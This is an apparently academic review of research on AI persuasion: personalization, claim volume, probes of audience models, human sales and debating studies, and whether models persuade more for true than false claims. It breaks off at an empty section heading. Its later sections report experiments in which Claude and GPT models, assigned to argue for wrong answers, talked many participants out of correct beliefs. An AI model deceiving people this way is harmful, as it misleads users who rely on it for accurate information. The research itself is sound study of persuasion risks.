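Some of a model's persuasiveness may come from the listener's beliefs about it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Tomaino and his co-author Jung told some participants they were talking with an AI and others they were talking with a person. In both cases, a language model wrote the replies and argued against the participant's initial position.

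People who thought they were talking with an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than people, often because they thought it had no real opinions or had fixed ones. Tomaino concludes that people did less to defend their own view because they saw little point in arguing with an AI.

Participants' beliefs about whether they were talking to a person may also have contributed to the effect of slowing the models down. A person could hardly write a 294-word reply within a second but could write 55 words in a minute and a half, so participants may have argued more with the restricted models because they took them for people. Long, instant replies also leave less time to think of objections. Neither possibility explains why claim counts also predicted persuasiveness among the human persuaders, so the volume of information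 probably still matters.

If people defend their views less against an AI, that advantage depends on what listeners expect, so training can't remove it by taking away a skill. A developer might reduce it by having the model invite objections and take them seriously, which would probably also improve its explanations. It is unclear whether the effect is as strong for subjects people care about more than when to exercise.

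### Many claims and good explanations

The evidence supports part of the case that persuasion is inseparable from general competence. The most persuasive models did a lot of what a good explainer does, finding relevant facts and presenting them clearly in reply to what someone had just said. The techniques that look most like a separate persuasive skill, such as storytelling and moral reframing, did little to change opinions, so a developer could probably train a model not to use them without making it much less persuasive about politics.

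But a model can make many claims without explaining well. Thirty-seven claims in a 14-minute conversation is about one every 23 seconds. The bricklayer might need only five facts to understand the pension bill: when he would get his pension, how much he would lose, how much the government would save, what would happen if he became too ill to work, and when the change would take effect. He might well understand these better if the model left out the other 32. Hackenburg and colleagues similarly worry that a rapid stream of claims could leave people unable to tell which ones matter.

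The models in these studies also chose their facts to support one side. None of the experiments compared them with a model that made as many claims, split evenly between the two sides. If such a model taught people as much but did not change their average opinion, the persuasion would come from the selection of facts. That selection depends more on the model's aim than on its competence, so the result would fit the view that developers can change whether a model persuades but not whether it is able to.

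Limiting the length and speed of the models' replies reduced persuasion without retraining. A chat service can easily impose this limit, but anyone running their own copy of the model can just as easily remove it. Even with the limit, the models were as persuasive as coached world championship debaters.

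## Modelling the audience and tailoring the message

A campaigner who knows that a bricklayer has bad knees can talk about how the pension bill treats people who become too ill to work, instead of guessing what he cares about. This kind of knowledge looks like the easiest part of persuasion to separate from general language competence, because a developer could stop giving the language model information about its users. Whether this would achieve much depends on how much tailoring adds to persuasion, and on whether explanation requires the same knowledge of the listener.

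### From a listener to a message

Tailoring takes three steps. The model infers what kind of person it is addressing, predicts how each thing it could say would affect such a person, and chooses the message with the largest predicted effect. If $x$ is everything the model has read about the listener, $z$ is a possible kind of listener, and $e(m,z)$ is the persuasive effect of message $m$ on that kind of listener, an ideal persuader sends

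$$m^* = \arg\max_m \sum_z P(z \mid x)\, e(m,z).$$

The probabilities $P(z \mid x)$ come from inference, the effects $e(m,z)$ come from prediction, and "arg max" means choosing the message that makes the sum largest.

A model can be good at one step of tailoring a message and bad at another. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which AI systems inferred personal attributes from Facebook likes, social media posts and messages. Predicting people's opinions seems to be harder. *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (Hackenburg and Margetts, 2024) describes a test of nine models on 22 American demographic groups. None of the models reproduced the groups' opinions accurately, even when told to answer as a member of the group. Those models are now several generations old,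 but even a model that can predict what most bricklayers think of a pension bill may not be able to predict which argument would change their minds.

Psychologists study a related ability with false-belief tasks. For example, Ann leaves her keys in a drawer, and Ben moves them to a coat pocket while she is out. Anyone who predicts that Ann will look in the drawer is tracking a belief that differs from the facts. Persuaders and teachers both need to do this, for instance when the bricklayer wrongly thinks the bill would abolish his pension. None of the personalization experiments below measured this ability separately, so they can't show whether models that are better at it persuade better.

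### Experiments with personal data

Early results on personalized messages were mixed. Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024), in *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, had ChatGPT write messages to match people's psychological profiles. Across seven sub-studies with 1,788 participants, these messages were significantly more influential than non-personalized ones.

Hackenburg and Margetts found no such advantage for political messages. They fed participants' demographic and political details into GPT-4 during the survey, and it wrote each person a message of about 200 words. Some participants got a message tailored to their real attributes, and others got one tailored to false attributes. A third group got the best message GPT-4 could write without any personal data. The table shows the persuasive effect of each message type in percentage points.

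| Issue | Real attributes | False attributes | No personal data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital privacy | 8.02 | 8.03 | 6.37 |
| Sanctions on China | 7.29 | 4.21 | 11.94 |
| Support for NATO | 5.62 | 0.96 | 8.37 |
| Renewable energy | 0.41 | 0.14 | 1.07 |
| Weighted average | 4.83 | 3.12 | 6.20 |

The average difference between accurately tailored and generic messages could easily be due to chance, but on China and NATO the tailored messages were clearly weaker. Each additional attribute used for tailoring raised the effect by 0.13 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. MIT News reported that another team, working before language models were used to write such messages, had found that targeting on one attribute gained as much as targeting on several.

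Salvi and colleagues then published a result that seemed to show a large benefit from tailoring. In their experiment, 900 people had short written debates on subjects such as school uniforms, against either GPT-4 or another participant. Half of the opponents received the participant's gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

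When GPT-4 had personal data about a participant, the odds that the participant would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2 per cent higher than with a human opponent who had no such data. Leaving out ties, GPT-4 was therefore more persuasive than these humans 1.812/2.812 = 64.4 per cent of the time. Without the data, GPT-4's odds were 21.9 per cent higher than the humans', a difference that could be due to chance. The data itself raised GPT-4's odds by about 49 per cent (1.812/1.219 = 1.49).

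Salvi and colleagues originally reported this increase as statistically significant (P = 0.04). Their *Author Correction* (September 2026) withdrew the claim because of a calculation error. The corrected P value is 0.07, and the 95 per cent interval runs from −2.9 to +127.6 per cent. The experiment still shows that GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than people, but not that the data caused this advantage. The 81.2 per cent figure is easy to misread. Dalmiere and colleagues, for instance, cite it as confirming how much personalization matters.

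The *Science* study gives a much more precise estimate. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalizing conversations:

- They put the participant's initial rating, and the participant's own explanation of it, into the model's instructions.
- They fine-tuned models on conversations that came with this information and nine demographic and political details.
- They gave the same data to a reward model, which used it to choose among draft replies.

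Personalization added an average of 0.43 percentage points (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no personalization method added more than 1 point in any experiment. The instruction to present many facts added about five times as much as the average for personalization.

### Why the gain is bounded

Suppose a campaign has two messages, and its audience consists of two groups of equal size. The messages move them by these amounts:

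| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 12 pp | 8 pp | 10 pp |
| Message B | 8 pp | 10 pp | 9 pp |

If the campaign has to send everyone the same message, it should choose A, which moves people by 10 pp on average. If it knew which group each person belonged to, it would send A to group 1 and B to group 2, for an average of (12 + 10)/2 = 11 pp. Perfect tailoring therefore adds only 1 pp, because A already works fairly well on group 2.

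In practice the campaign has to guess. If it guesses correctly 75 per cent of the time, group 1 moves by 0.75 × 12 + 0.25 × 8 = 11 pp and group 2 by 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 8 = 9.5 pp. The average is 10.25 pp, so a quarter of wrong guesses costs three quarters of the gain. If $p$ is the share of correct guesses, the average effect is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[12p + 8(1-p)\big] + \tfrac{1}{2}\big[10p + 8(1-p)\big] = 8 + 3p.$$

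This is less than 10 whenever $p$ is below two thirds, so a campaign with guesses that poor would do better to send everyone A.

The gain would be much larger if the groups needed very different messages. If message A moved them by 16 and 2 pp and message B by 2 and 16 pp, the best single message would average 9 pp and perfect tailoring 16 pp. But Hackenburg and Margetts cite research suggesting that political messages usually move different kinds of people in similar ways. The 2026 comparison with human persuaders is consistent with this. Hackenburg and colleagues divided the audience by 14 characteristics into 49 overlapping subgroups, and the models, which all had the information prompt, had a statistically significant lead in 45 of them. A language model can also write a new message for each person instead of choosing between two, but this increases the possible gain only to the extent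 that people respond differently.

### Why the results differ

Part of the disagreement comes from what researchers compare tailored messages with. In Hackenburg and Margetts's experiment, generic messages were 3.08 percentage points more persuasive than messages tailored to false attributes. Messages tailored to the real attributes were 1.71 points more persuasive than those tailored to false ones, though that difference could be chance. Tailoring may have drawn GPT-4 away from the strongest general case, or led it to write for a stereotype of, say, an older Democrat. If so, a study that compared only matched and mismatched messages would find a benefit from matching even though a generic message would have worked at least as well.

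*The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky, 2024) studied political ads matched to personality. It estimates that going from a typical mismatch to a perfect match would persuade another 2,490 people out of every 100,000. *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?* (2026) compared correctly personalized, wrongly personalized and generic donation appeals. Wrongly personalized appeals did worse than generic ones in both of its studies, while correctly personalized appeals beat generic ones in only one.

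How studies measure persuasion also matters. Simchon and colleagues counted people as persuaded if they rated an ad's persuasiveness above the middle of a five-point scale, but people can rate an ad as persuasive without changing their minds. *Sensed but Not Told* (2026) reviews experiments in which a chatbot's emotional language and apparent personality changed people's trust and empathy without consistently changing their donations. Hackenburg and Margetts point out in their *Reply to Teeny and Matz* (2024) that they measured attitude change directly, unlike several of the studies that found a benefit.

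Teeny and Matz argued that simple demographic data should be expected to produce a null result, and that rich psychological profiles would work better. Hackenburg and Margetts replied that age, race and party strongly shape political attitudes and that real campaigns have access to this information. The *Science* study has since somewhat weakened the case for richer data, because its models were given each person's own reasons for their opinion and still gained less than 1 percentage point from tailoring.

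The gain may also be small because a model without personal data still reads what the listener writes during the conversation. The experiment therefore measured only the value of knowing the person in advance. If the bricklayer mentions his knees in his first message, a profile that lists his occupation adds little. Length may matter too. Salvi and colleagues limited GPT-4 to one or two sentences per stage of the debate, so it had to choose its argument carefully. A model with room for dozens of claims can use both message A and message B instead of choosing between them.

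These explanations fit the *Science* study better than they fit *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. In the latter, four kinds of AI persuasion generally moved attitudes by 2.5 to 4 percentage points, but neither tailored messages nor conversations had a demonstrable advantage over one generic message. The evidence suggests that personal data usually adds little to political persuasion, and it is less clear about consumer choices and donations.

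### Five days of memory

Most of these experiments involved a single message or conversation, while a chatbot with memory may learn about someone over months. Researchers at Google DeepMind came closer to this situation in *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), in which 992 people discussed relationships with a model for 15 to 20 minutes a day on five consecutive days. One group's model received summaries of the earlier conversations, another's received a profile based on a long survey, and the third's received no personal information.

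Participants noticed the personalization, but it mostly made no difference. As the days passed, people in all three groups felt closer to the model and rated it as more competent and useful, with no difference between groups. In a test of overreliance, people with a personalized model were no more likely to accept its impossible suggestions for using a household object. The memory group accepted slightly more of its plausible suggestions, but this result was exploratory and not corrected for multiple tests.

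After the first session, both personalized groups (memory and survey) reported being less willing to take the model's advice than the group without personalization. The memory group's model had no stored information about its users yet, so personal knowledge can't explain that group's lower willingness. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the instructions to personalize may be responsible. The survey group's willingness then rose faster than that of the group without personalization, and had largely caught up by the last day.

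Memory may also help a model learn more about its user. The number of personal details people revealed grew faster in the memory group than in the group without personalization, although people didn't report being more open. A persuader could use those details, but Akbulut and colleagues didn't give their models a conclusion to argue for, so the trial can't show whether long acquaintance makes targeted persuasion more effective.

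### Looking for the audience model inside the network

If a language model kept its picture of the listener in one identifiable place, a developer might be able to remove it directly. Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025), in *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, looked for such information with *linear probes*. A probe is a simple classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the network computes while it processes text. For a yes-or-no question, it works out

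$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}},$$

where $h$ is the list of activations, and training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The result $p$ is the estimated probability that the answer is yes, for example that the listener has been persuaded.

The researchers trained probes on Llama 3.2 3B to recognize persuasion, the listener's personality, and the type of appeal (logical, emotional, or based on credibility). They used about 100 conversations written by GPT-4o for each category. They then tested the probes on other model-written dialogues and on conversations in which one person asked another to donate to charity.

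The persuasion probe perfectly separated successful from unsuccessful attempts at the second-last turn of the model-written dialogues. On the human dialogues, it did best around the middle, when people usually said whether they would donate. The probe therefore seems to detect when someone is announcing a decision, which is much easier than predicting what will cause that decision. In one failed attempt, its estimate also rose when the speakers exchanged friendly goodbyes.

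Compared with asking a language model, probes for personality were best at estimating extraversion but worse at conscientiousness and agreeableness. In one conversation, the agreeableness score dropped sharply when the listener asked a clarifying question. That would be a bad mistake for a tutor, since pupils who ask questions are often paying attention.

Jaipersaud and colleagues applied the probes to finished dialogues that Llama hadn't written. Their results show that a model's activations contain some information about listeners, but not that the model uses this information when it persuades. The researchers also didn't try to remove the information. Much of what the probes detected, such as agreement, doubt and irritation, would also be useful to anyone explaining something.

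### Withholding data and removing inference

Stored data is the easiest kind of personal information to withhold from a model. *Personalized to Persuade* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Claude let users enter details such as their occupation and interests, and that both store memories from earlier conversations. A developer could switch these features off for political subjects. In Akbulut and colleagues' trial, people without personalization found the model just as useful, so users might lose little, at least when they want advice about relationships. But the model would probably be only slightly less persuasive. Going by the average in the *Science* study, a model that moved people by 10 percentage points with personal data would still move them by more than 9.5 points without it.

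Warning people instead seems less reliable. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues tested pop-up warnings on personality-matched political ads in three studies (*Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, 2025). The matched ads kept an advantage despite the warnings.

Removing the model's ability to infer things about people during a conversation would do more damage. Suppose a pupil writes that 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5. A good tutor infers that the pupil added the top numbers and then the bottom numbers, and might point out that 2/5 is less than the half they started with. A tutor who can't infer the mistake can only repeat the rule for adding fractions. The earlier formula also describes tutoring if we replace the persuasive effect $e(m,z)$ with the expected improvement in the pupil's understanding and keep the inference about the listener the same.

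The overlap is just as large in politics, where an explainer would need to correct the bricklayer's mistake about his pension and a campaigner against the bill could exploit it. Of the 14 characteristics in the 2026 comparison with human persuaders, only people's initial attitudes and how much they already knew about the issue reliably affected the size of the models' lead. The lead was larger among people who knew less. This doesn't show that the models used information about what people knew, but a tutor needs that information.

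A developer could train a model to infer what people know and misunderstand, but not their personality or politics. The model could probably still do most tutoring, since a pupil's mistake with fractions has little to do with their personality. But the loss in persuasive power would probably also be modest, because the experiments found only small or inconsistent gains from matching messages to personality or politics.

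Researchers could test whether even this limited separation is possible by having a model diagnose pupils' mistakes and write political messages to different kinds of voters, both before and after such training. If the diagnoses stayed as accurate but the messages stopped varying with the reader, the training would have separated the use of an audience model for tutoring from its use for campaigning. Researchers would still have to check whether the model had lost the ability to tailor its messages or had only stopped doing so unprompted.

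## Persuasive skill and verbal intelligence in people

Some people may already have the combination that a developer wants in a language model, explaining well but persuading poorly, since some good teachers would make poor salespeople. None of the studies below measured both abilities in the same people, so the evidence comes from related abilities and from jobs that depend on persuasion.

### Verbal, social and emotional intelligence

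In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others. Later researchers found the same pattern across almost all mental tests, and psychologists call it the *positive manifold*. People with large vocabularies, for example, tend to be better than average at arithmetic and at picturing how a shape would look from behind.

A widely used model explains the pattern with three layers. General intelligence is at the top and influences performance on every test. Below it are broad abilities such as spatial reasoning and verbal ability (skill in understanding and using words). Narrow skills such as spelling are at the bottom. The broad abilities correlate imperfectly, so a person can be strong in one and weak in another.

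In 1920, the American psychologist Edward Thorndike proposed that dealing with people takes a different kind of intelligence from dealing with ideas or machines. He thought this intelligence was easy to observe in nurseries and salesrooms but hard to measure with a laboratory test. Early tests of it used written questions about social situations, and people with higher verbal ability tended to score higher.

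Tests of *emotional intelligence* use tasks such as naming the emotion in a face or choosing how to calm an angry colleague. In 2014 Carolyn MacCann and colleagues compared several statistical models of how such tests relate to other mental tests and concluded that emotional intelligence is one of the broad abilities in the middle layer. Evans, Hughes and Steptoe-Warren (2019), in *A Conceptual Replication of Emotional Intelligence as a Second-Stratum Factor of Intelligence*, found further support for this using different tests on 830 people.

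After correction for noise, emotional intelligence correlates with the other broad abilities at about 0.6. This is about as strong as the link between general capability and most of the rational persuasion tests in language models. If scores follow bell curves, the correlation also gives a rough idea of how often the abilities separate. Among people whose verbal ability is two standard deviations above average (roughly the top 2 per cent), the share with below-average emotional intelligence would be

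$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{-0.6 \times 2}{\sqrt{1-0.6^2}}\right) = \Phi(-1.5) \approx 0.07,$$

where $\Phi$ is the share of a bell curve that lies below a given value. That is about one person in fifteen, compared with one in two if the abilities were unrelated. The combination would be unusual but far from impossible.

A single score may also overstate how unified emotional intelligence is. *How multidimensional is emotional intelligence* divides each score into parts due to general ability and to a particular emotional skill. Only emotion regulation had enough reliable variation of its own to justify a separate score. Staying calm after a refusal may help a door-to-door salesperson, but it is not obviously useful to a chatbot. Recognizing what another person feels seems more relevant to persuasion, and it was harder to distinguish from general ability.

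### Intelligence and sales

Sales records partly reflect how well people persuade customers, but they also depend on the product, the territory and how many customers someone visits. In *A Meta-Analytic Review of Predictors of Job Performance for Salespeople*, Vinchur and colleagues (1998) combined earlier studies and analyzed supervisors' ratings separately from objective sales.

| Characteristic of the salesperson | Correlation with supervisors' ratings | Correlation with objective sales |
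|---|---|---|
| General cognitive ability | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Achievement (part of conscientiousness) | 0.25 | 0.41 |
| Potency (part of extraversion) | 0.28 | 0.26 |
| Age | 0.26 | −0.06 |

More intelligent salespeople got better ratings from their supervisors but sold hardly any more. Supervisors may value product knowledge and careful paperwork as well as sales, or they may just be impressed by clever staff.

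One objection is that companies hire mainly from the upper part of the ability range, which makes correlations among their employees smaller than in the wider population. The usual correction is

$$r_{\text{corrected}} = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1+r^2(u^2-1)}},$$

where $r$ is the correlation among employees and $u$ is how many times more widely ability varies in the wider population. Even if ability varied twice as much there, 0.04 would rise only to about 0.08. Chance variation in sales doesn't explain the low figure very well either, since achievement still correlated with sales at 0.41.

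The 0.41 suggests another reason why sales figures measure persuasive skill poorly, even when the records are accurate. A diligent person may sell more by visiting more customers without being any better at persuading each one.

Later evidence is mixed. *When Intelligence is (Dys)Functional for Achieving Sales Performance* (Verbeke, Belschak and colleagues, 2008) cites a 2001 meta-analysis that also found little relation between intelligence and objective sales. The average correlation between intelligence and sales performance was higher, at 0.23, across 12 correlations from research published between 1982 and 2008, covering 1,928 salespeople. This average combines sales records with ratings of performance, so it doesn't contradict the 0.04.

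### Intelligence combined with social competence

Verbeke and colleagues suspected that intelligence helps only salespeople who can also deal with customers. They tested all 171 salespeople at a Dutch company that sold print advertising, and compared the results with a year of sales figures, adjusted for each person's target. They then repeated the study with 107 salespeople from 31 firms in fields such as banking and IT, this time asking sales managers to rate performance from sales data.

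Intelligence and social competence were almost unrelated, with correlations of 0.03 in the advertising company and 0.04 in the mixed group. Intelligence correlated with sales performance at −0.16 in the advertising company and 0.01 in the mixed group. Managers rated performance in the mixed group, yet the correlation is far below the 0.40 that Vinchur and colleagues found for supervisor ratings. The managers were told to rely on sales data, which may have removed much of the advantage that intelligent staff normally have in ratings.

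The effect of intelligence depended on social competence. Let $G$ be intelligence and $S$ social competence, both in standard deviations from the average. For a person with average thinking styles, the advertising company's results are approximately

$$\text{sales} \approx -0.06\,G + 0.01\,S + 0.24\,GS.$$

The effect of one more standard deviation of intelligence is therefore $-0.06 + 0.24S$. This is 0.18 for someone one standard deviation above average in social competence and −0.30 for someone one standard deviation below. In the mixed group, the corresponding effects were about 0.23 and −0.25. In both samples, highly intelligent people with low social competence sold the least.

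Verbeke and colleagues also conclude that people who scored high on both intelligence and social competence sold the most. The coefficients support this in the mixed group but not in the advertising company, where the equation gives 0.19 for someone one standard deviation above average on both measures and 0.29 for someone one standard deviation below. The researchers note that the low-scoring group sold fairly well, perhaps because customers didn't find them intimidating. The combination of the two measures added only 2 percentage points to the explained variation in sales in the advertising company and 7 in the mixed group.

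The near-zero correlation between intelligence and social competence is weak evidence that they are separate. The intelligence test asked people to match abstract figures, so it didn't measure verbal ability. The salespeople rated their own social competence with statements such as "I deal effectively with people", and they could sincerely misjudge themselves. Findings also differ on how the two combine. In the Dutch samples, social competence helped the more intelligent salespeople most. But Verbeke and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Côté and Miners in which high emotional competence seemed to compensate for lower intelligence.

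Even if the pattern is real, these poor sellers may not have the combination of abilities a developer wants. Verbeke and colleagues suggest that clever salespeople with little social competence fail partly because they don't notice when customers can't follow them, and someone with that problem would also explain a pension bill badly. A useful model would need to understand what the bricklayer doesn't know but be bad at changing his mind, and neither sample contains evidence of people like that.

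### A persuasion tournament

Hackenburg and colleagues measured persuasion much more directly in their 2026 experiments. Before the main experiments, they ran a three-week tournament to find unusually persuasive people. Over four rounds, 1,154 online workers held 9,475 conversations with 2,634 listeners, and the most persuasive workers advanced. The researchers invited about the top tenth to the main experiment, and 87 took part.

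| Human persuaders | Preparation | Persuasive effect |
|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 pp |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the issues | 6.9 pp |
| 87 tournament winners | About 3 hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 pp |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research and 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 pp |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | About 16 hours of paid research and 7 hours of practice in total | 9.7 pp |

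The tournament winners moved listeners by 2.5 percentage points more than random laypeople did. Practice, twice the hourly pay and the chance of a £1,000 prize may explain part of this difference, but some of the winners were probably better persuaders from the start.

The debaters had competed for almost nine years on average, and reaching the semifinals of a major debating championship presumably takes strong verbal skills. Yet they moved listeners by only 1.1 points more than the tournament winners, though they had done much more research. This suggests that exceptional verbal skill adds little to persuasion once someone can argue competently. But the researchers selected people for their success in persuasion or debating, not their verbal test scores, so the experiment can't show how verbal ability and persuasion correlate.

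Individual persuaders in the same group also differed surprisingly little. Their pooled standard deviation was 0.7 points, which would put about two thirds of a group within 0.7 points of its average. Tournament winners seem to have varied more. The researchers estimated a 0.09 per cent chance that a new persuader from that group would beat the language models' average, which implies a standard deviation of about 2 points. Using their statistical model, they detected no spread among the debaters before coaching.

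Debaters may still differ in how persuasive they are. Each held about 18 conversations on average, and listeners' opinions can shift a lot for reasons unrelated to the persuader. To avoid mistaking luck for talent, the researchers moved each person's estimate towards the group average, and moved it further when there was less evidence. The highest of the 318 adjusted estimates was 9.9 percentage points, for a coached debater, which was below the models' average. Without the adjustment, three people scored above the models at the usual level of statistical significance, fewer than the 16 or so expected by chance alone.

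If people who differ in talent and training persuade almost equally well, there may be little separate persuasive skill for a developer to find or remove. But typed chat may hide such a skill, because it removes tone of voice, facial expressions and any relationship built up over time, which may matter more in doorstep canvassing. Hackenburg and colleagues add that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better than the people they tested.

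### Coaching the debaters

Coaching is a more direct test of whether people who already argue well can be trained to persuade better. In two four-hour sessions, the 43 returning debaters used a tool that showed how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the listener. They could also pick any point in those conversations and see what the AI would have written there, or chat with the AI.

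Afterwards, the debaters wrote 19 per cent more words per message and made 54 per cent more fact-checkable claims per conversation. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 percentage point in a direct comparison, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so the gain could be due to chance.

It is tempting to conclude that making more claims doesn't help people persuade. But the expected gain was small too. The limits on the models' length and speed reduced their claims from about 37 to 12 per conversation and their effect by 4.2 points, or about 2.6 points for each halving. At the same rate, 54 per cent more claims should add

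$$2.6 \times \log_2(1.54) \approx 1.6 \text{ points},$$

which is well inside the interval. The experiment was too imprecise to tell a gain of 1.6 from no gain.

The debaters' results are a better hint of a separate skill. If an extra 1.6 claims amounted to a 54 per cent increase, the debaters went from about 3 claims per conversation to between 4 and 5. They were then about as persuasive as the restricted models, which made about 12. In an analysis that adjusted for the number of claims and included the restricted models, people were 1.4 points more persuasive than models, though the interval (−0.1 to 3.0) just includes zero. Debaters may have chosen better facts or used them more effectively, but good explainers need that skill as well.

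### When language and social understanding come apart

Developmental conditions and brain injuries sometimes separate language from social understanding more sharply. Some autistic people speak fluently and have large vocabularies but find it hard to tell when a listener has lost interest or is being sarcastic. People with Williams syndrome, a rare genetic condition, often talk easily and readily approach strangers, yet many misjudge what others intend. Some people with aphasia, a loss of language that often follows a stroke, can barely form a sentence but still pass tests that require them to work out what another person believes.

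These cases are limited evidence that language and social understanding are separate. Autistic people differ greatly from one another, and those with better language tend to do better on false-belief tests, so the two abilities are still connected. Most people with Williams syndrome have an intellectual disability, and their language is strong mainly in comparison with their other abilities. Patients with aphasia usually learned language and social understanding together, decades before their injury. Their cases show that an adult can keep social understanding after losing language, but not that anyone could have learned it without language.

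Clinical tests of social understanding also don't measure persuasion. Someone who misses sarcasm might still persuade a listener by giving many relevant facts, which was the models' most effective strategy in political conversations.

### From people to language models

A person who reasons and explains well but can't persuade would show that this combination is possible, though not that a network trained on human text has the same separation. A language model learns to predict the writing of salespeople, barristers and shy specialists, so it has to be able to imitate all of them. The specialist's unpersuasive writing is only one of the styles it learns, and a different instruction may make it write like the barrister instead.

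Some of the reasons persuasive skill differs from verbal intelligence in people may not apply to models. Two equally articulate people may sell different amounts because one dreads rejection and the other makes twenty more calls a week. A chatbot doesn't need courage to contact a stranger or energy to hold another conversation. If drive and temperament explain why some articulate people persuade badly, their example isn't evidence of a separate persuasive skill that a developer could remove from a model.

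A strong correlation in people wouldn't prove that the abilities are inseparable in models. Among children of different ages, shoe size correlates with vocabulary because both increase as children grow, but neither causes the other. Verbal and social skills might likewise develop together in people because the same schooling and health help both. In that case, the correlation wouldn't rule out training a model in a way that changes one skill without the other.

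## Making models more convincing for true claims than for false ones

To separate persuasion by truth, a developer would have to widen a model's *truth asymmetry*, its persuasive effect for true claims minus its effect for false ones:

$$A = E_{\text{true}} - E_{\text{false}}$$

Suppose a model tells one group of voters that a pension bill would delay their pension by two years, which is true, and raises their agreement with this claim by 14 percentage points compared with a control group. It tells another group that the bill would abolish their pension, which is false, and raises their agreement with that claim by 10 points. The model's truth asymmetry is the difference between the two effects, or 4 points. Training that cut the false claim's effect to 2 points without changing the true claim's effect would raise the asymmetry to 12. But a model with effects of 6 points for the true claim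 and 0 for the false one would also score higher than the original, despite being much worse at convincing people of the truth. Researchers therefore need to report both effects as well as the difference.

A model could be more convincing when it argues for true claims because listeners notice flaws in false arguments, or because an opponent points them out. The model might also argue less well for false claims, either because it lacks good evidence or because it holds back. A developer can retrain the model or add an opponent, but has little control over what listeners notice.

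### What listeners notice

In political conversations, listeners seem to notice few inaccurate claims. In their 2026 comparison of models with expert humans, Hackenburg and colleagues asked people whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The answers had a correlation of only 0.05 with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. The researchers didn't assign inaccurate claims at random, though, and few people could check a statistic about UK policy in the middle of a chat.

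Listeners have a better chance of telling true claims from false ones on quiz questions, because they already know some of the answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 888 people each answer ten two-option questions on trivia, common illusions and forecasts. Some worked alone. The others chatted about each question with a persuader, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who argued for the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the answer they had been assigned to argue for.

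| Quiz takers | Correct answers | Compared with working alone |
|---|---|---|
| Working alone | 70.2% | |
| Claude argued for the right answer | 82.4% | +12.2 points |
| A person argued for the right answer | 78.0% | +7.8 points |
| Claude argued for the wrong answer | 55.1% | −15.1 points |
| A person argued for the wrong answer | 62.4% | −7.8 points |

Quiz takers chose Claude's answer 89 per cent of the time when it was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. Nearly all of that gap existed without Claude, since people working alone chose the right answer 70 per cent of the time and the wrong one 30 per cent. Compared with working alone, Claude increased the share of people choosing its answer by 19 percentage points when it was right and 16 when it was wrong.

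Comparing the raw changes in accuracy slightly understates the advantage of true arguments, because fewer answers could improve than could get worse. Out of 100 answers, about 30 would have been wrong without help, and an honest Claude corrected a net 12 of them, or 41 per cent. About 70 would have been right, and a deceptive Claude made a net 15 of them wrong, or 22 per cent. People therefore resisted false arguments more than true ones, but the deceptive Claude still did at least as much harm as the honest one did good.

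People also became more resistant to Claude's arguments for wrong answers with experience. The success rate of these arguments fell by about 1.6 percentage points per question over the ten questions, while Claude's success rate with right answers didn't detectably change. People who stayed at least 80 per cent confident in the right answer while Claude argued against it followed Claude's advice less often afterwards.

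*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) helps explain when listeners resist persuasion. Participants answered 30 questions, mostly about physics and probability, and said how confident they were in each answer. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, which was GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments. On the questions people were least sure about, true answers were no more persuasive than false ones. In the first experiment, GPT-4.5 persuaded people 82 per cent of the time when its answer was false and 76 per cent when it was true, a difference that could easily be chance.

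On questions that people had answered confidently, the model was more persuasive when it was right than when it was wrong. In the opening conversations of the first two experiments, before the model had any track record, it won 84 per cent of disagreements when it was right and 57 per cent when it was wrong. In the third experiment, a model that was always right also won more often in conversation than one that was always wrong (81 per cent against 48), at least among participants who never learned the correct answers. The difference disappeared when the model stated its answer without giving reasons, possibly because reasons give a knowledgeable listener something to check.

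The model often talked even confident participants out of correct answers. The last conversation in the third experiment was about the question each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, which averaged 95 per cent. Among participants who had not been told that the model was wrong in all four earlier conversations, it talked 48 per cent out of their correct answer. Among those who had seen the right answer after every conversation, the figure was 21 per cent.

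Listeners are therefore somewhat harder to convince of false claims than of true ones, but mostly on subjects they already know. This is unfortunate, because people usually ask for explanations of things they don't know. The bricklayer can't spot a false claim about the pension bill if he is asking the model what the bill says, and he won't learn which answers were wrong until the bill takes effect.

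In the fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues compared GPT-5 with human persuaders on questions that people had answered confidently. Human persuaders won 65 per cent of disagreements when arguing for the truth and 33 per cent when arguing for a falsehood. GPT-5 won 78 and 63 per cent, a smaller gap that could be due to chance. Human persuaders did worst, at 26 per cent, when they had to defend a false answer they had earlier rejected themselves. Perhaps they argued half-heartedly or couldn't think of good reasons. A model that can write a plausible case for anything doesn't have this handicap, so developers may have to make it less persuasive when it argues for falsehoods.

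### Accuracy and persuasion in politics

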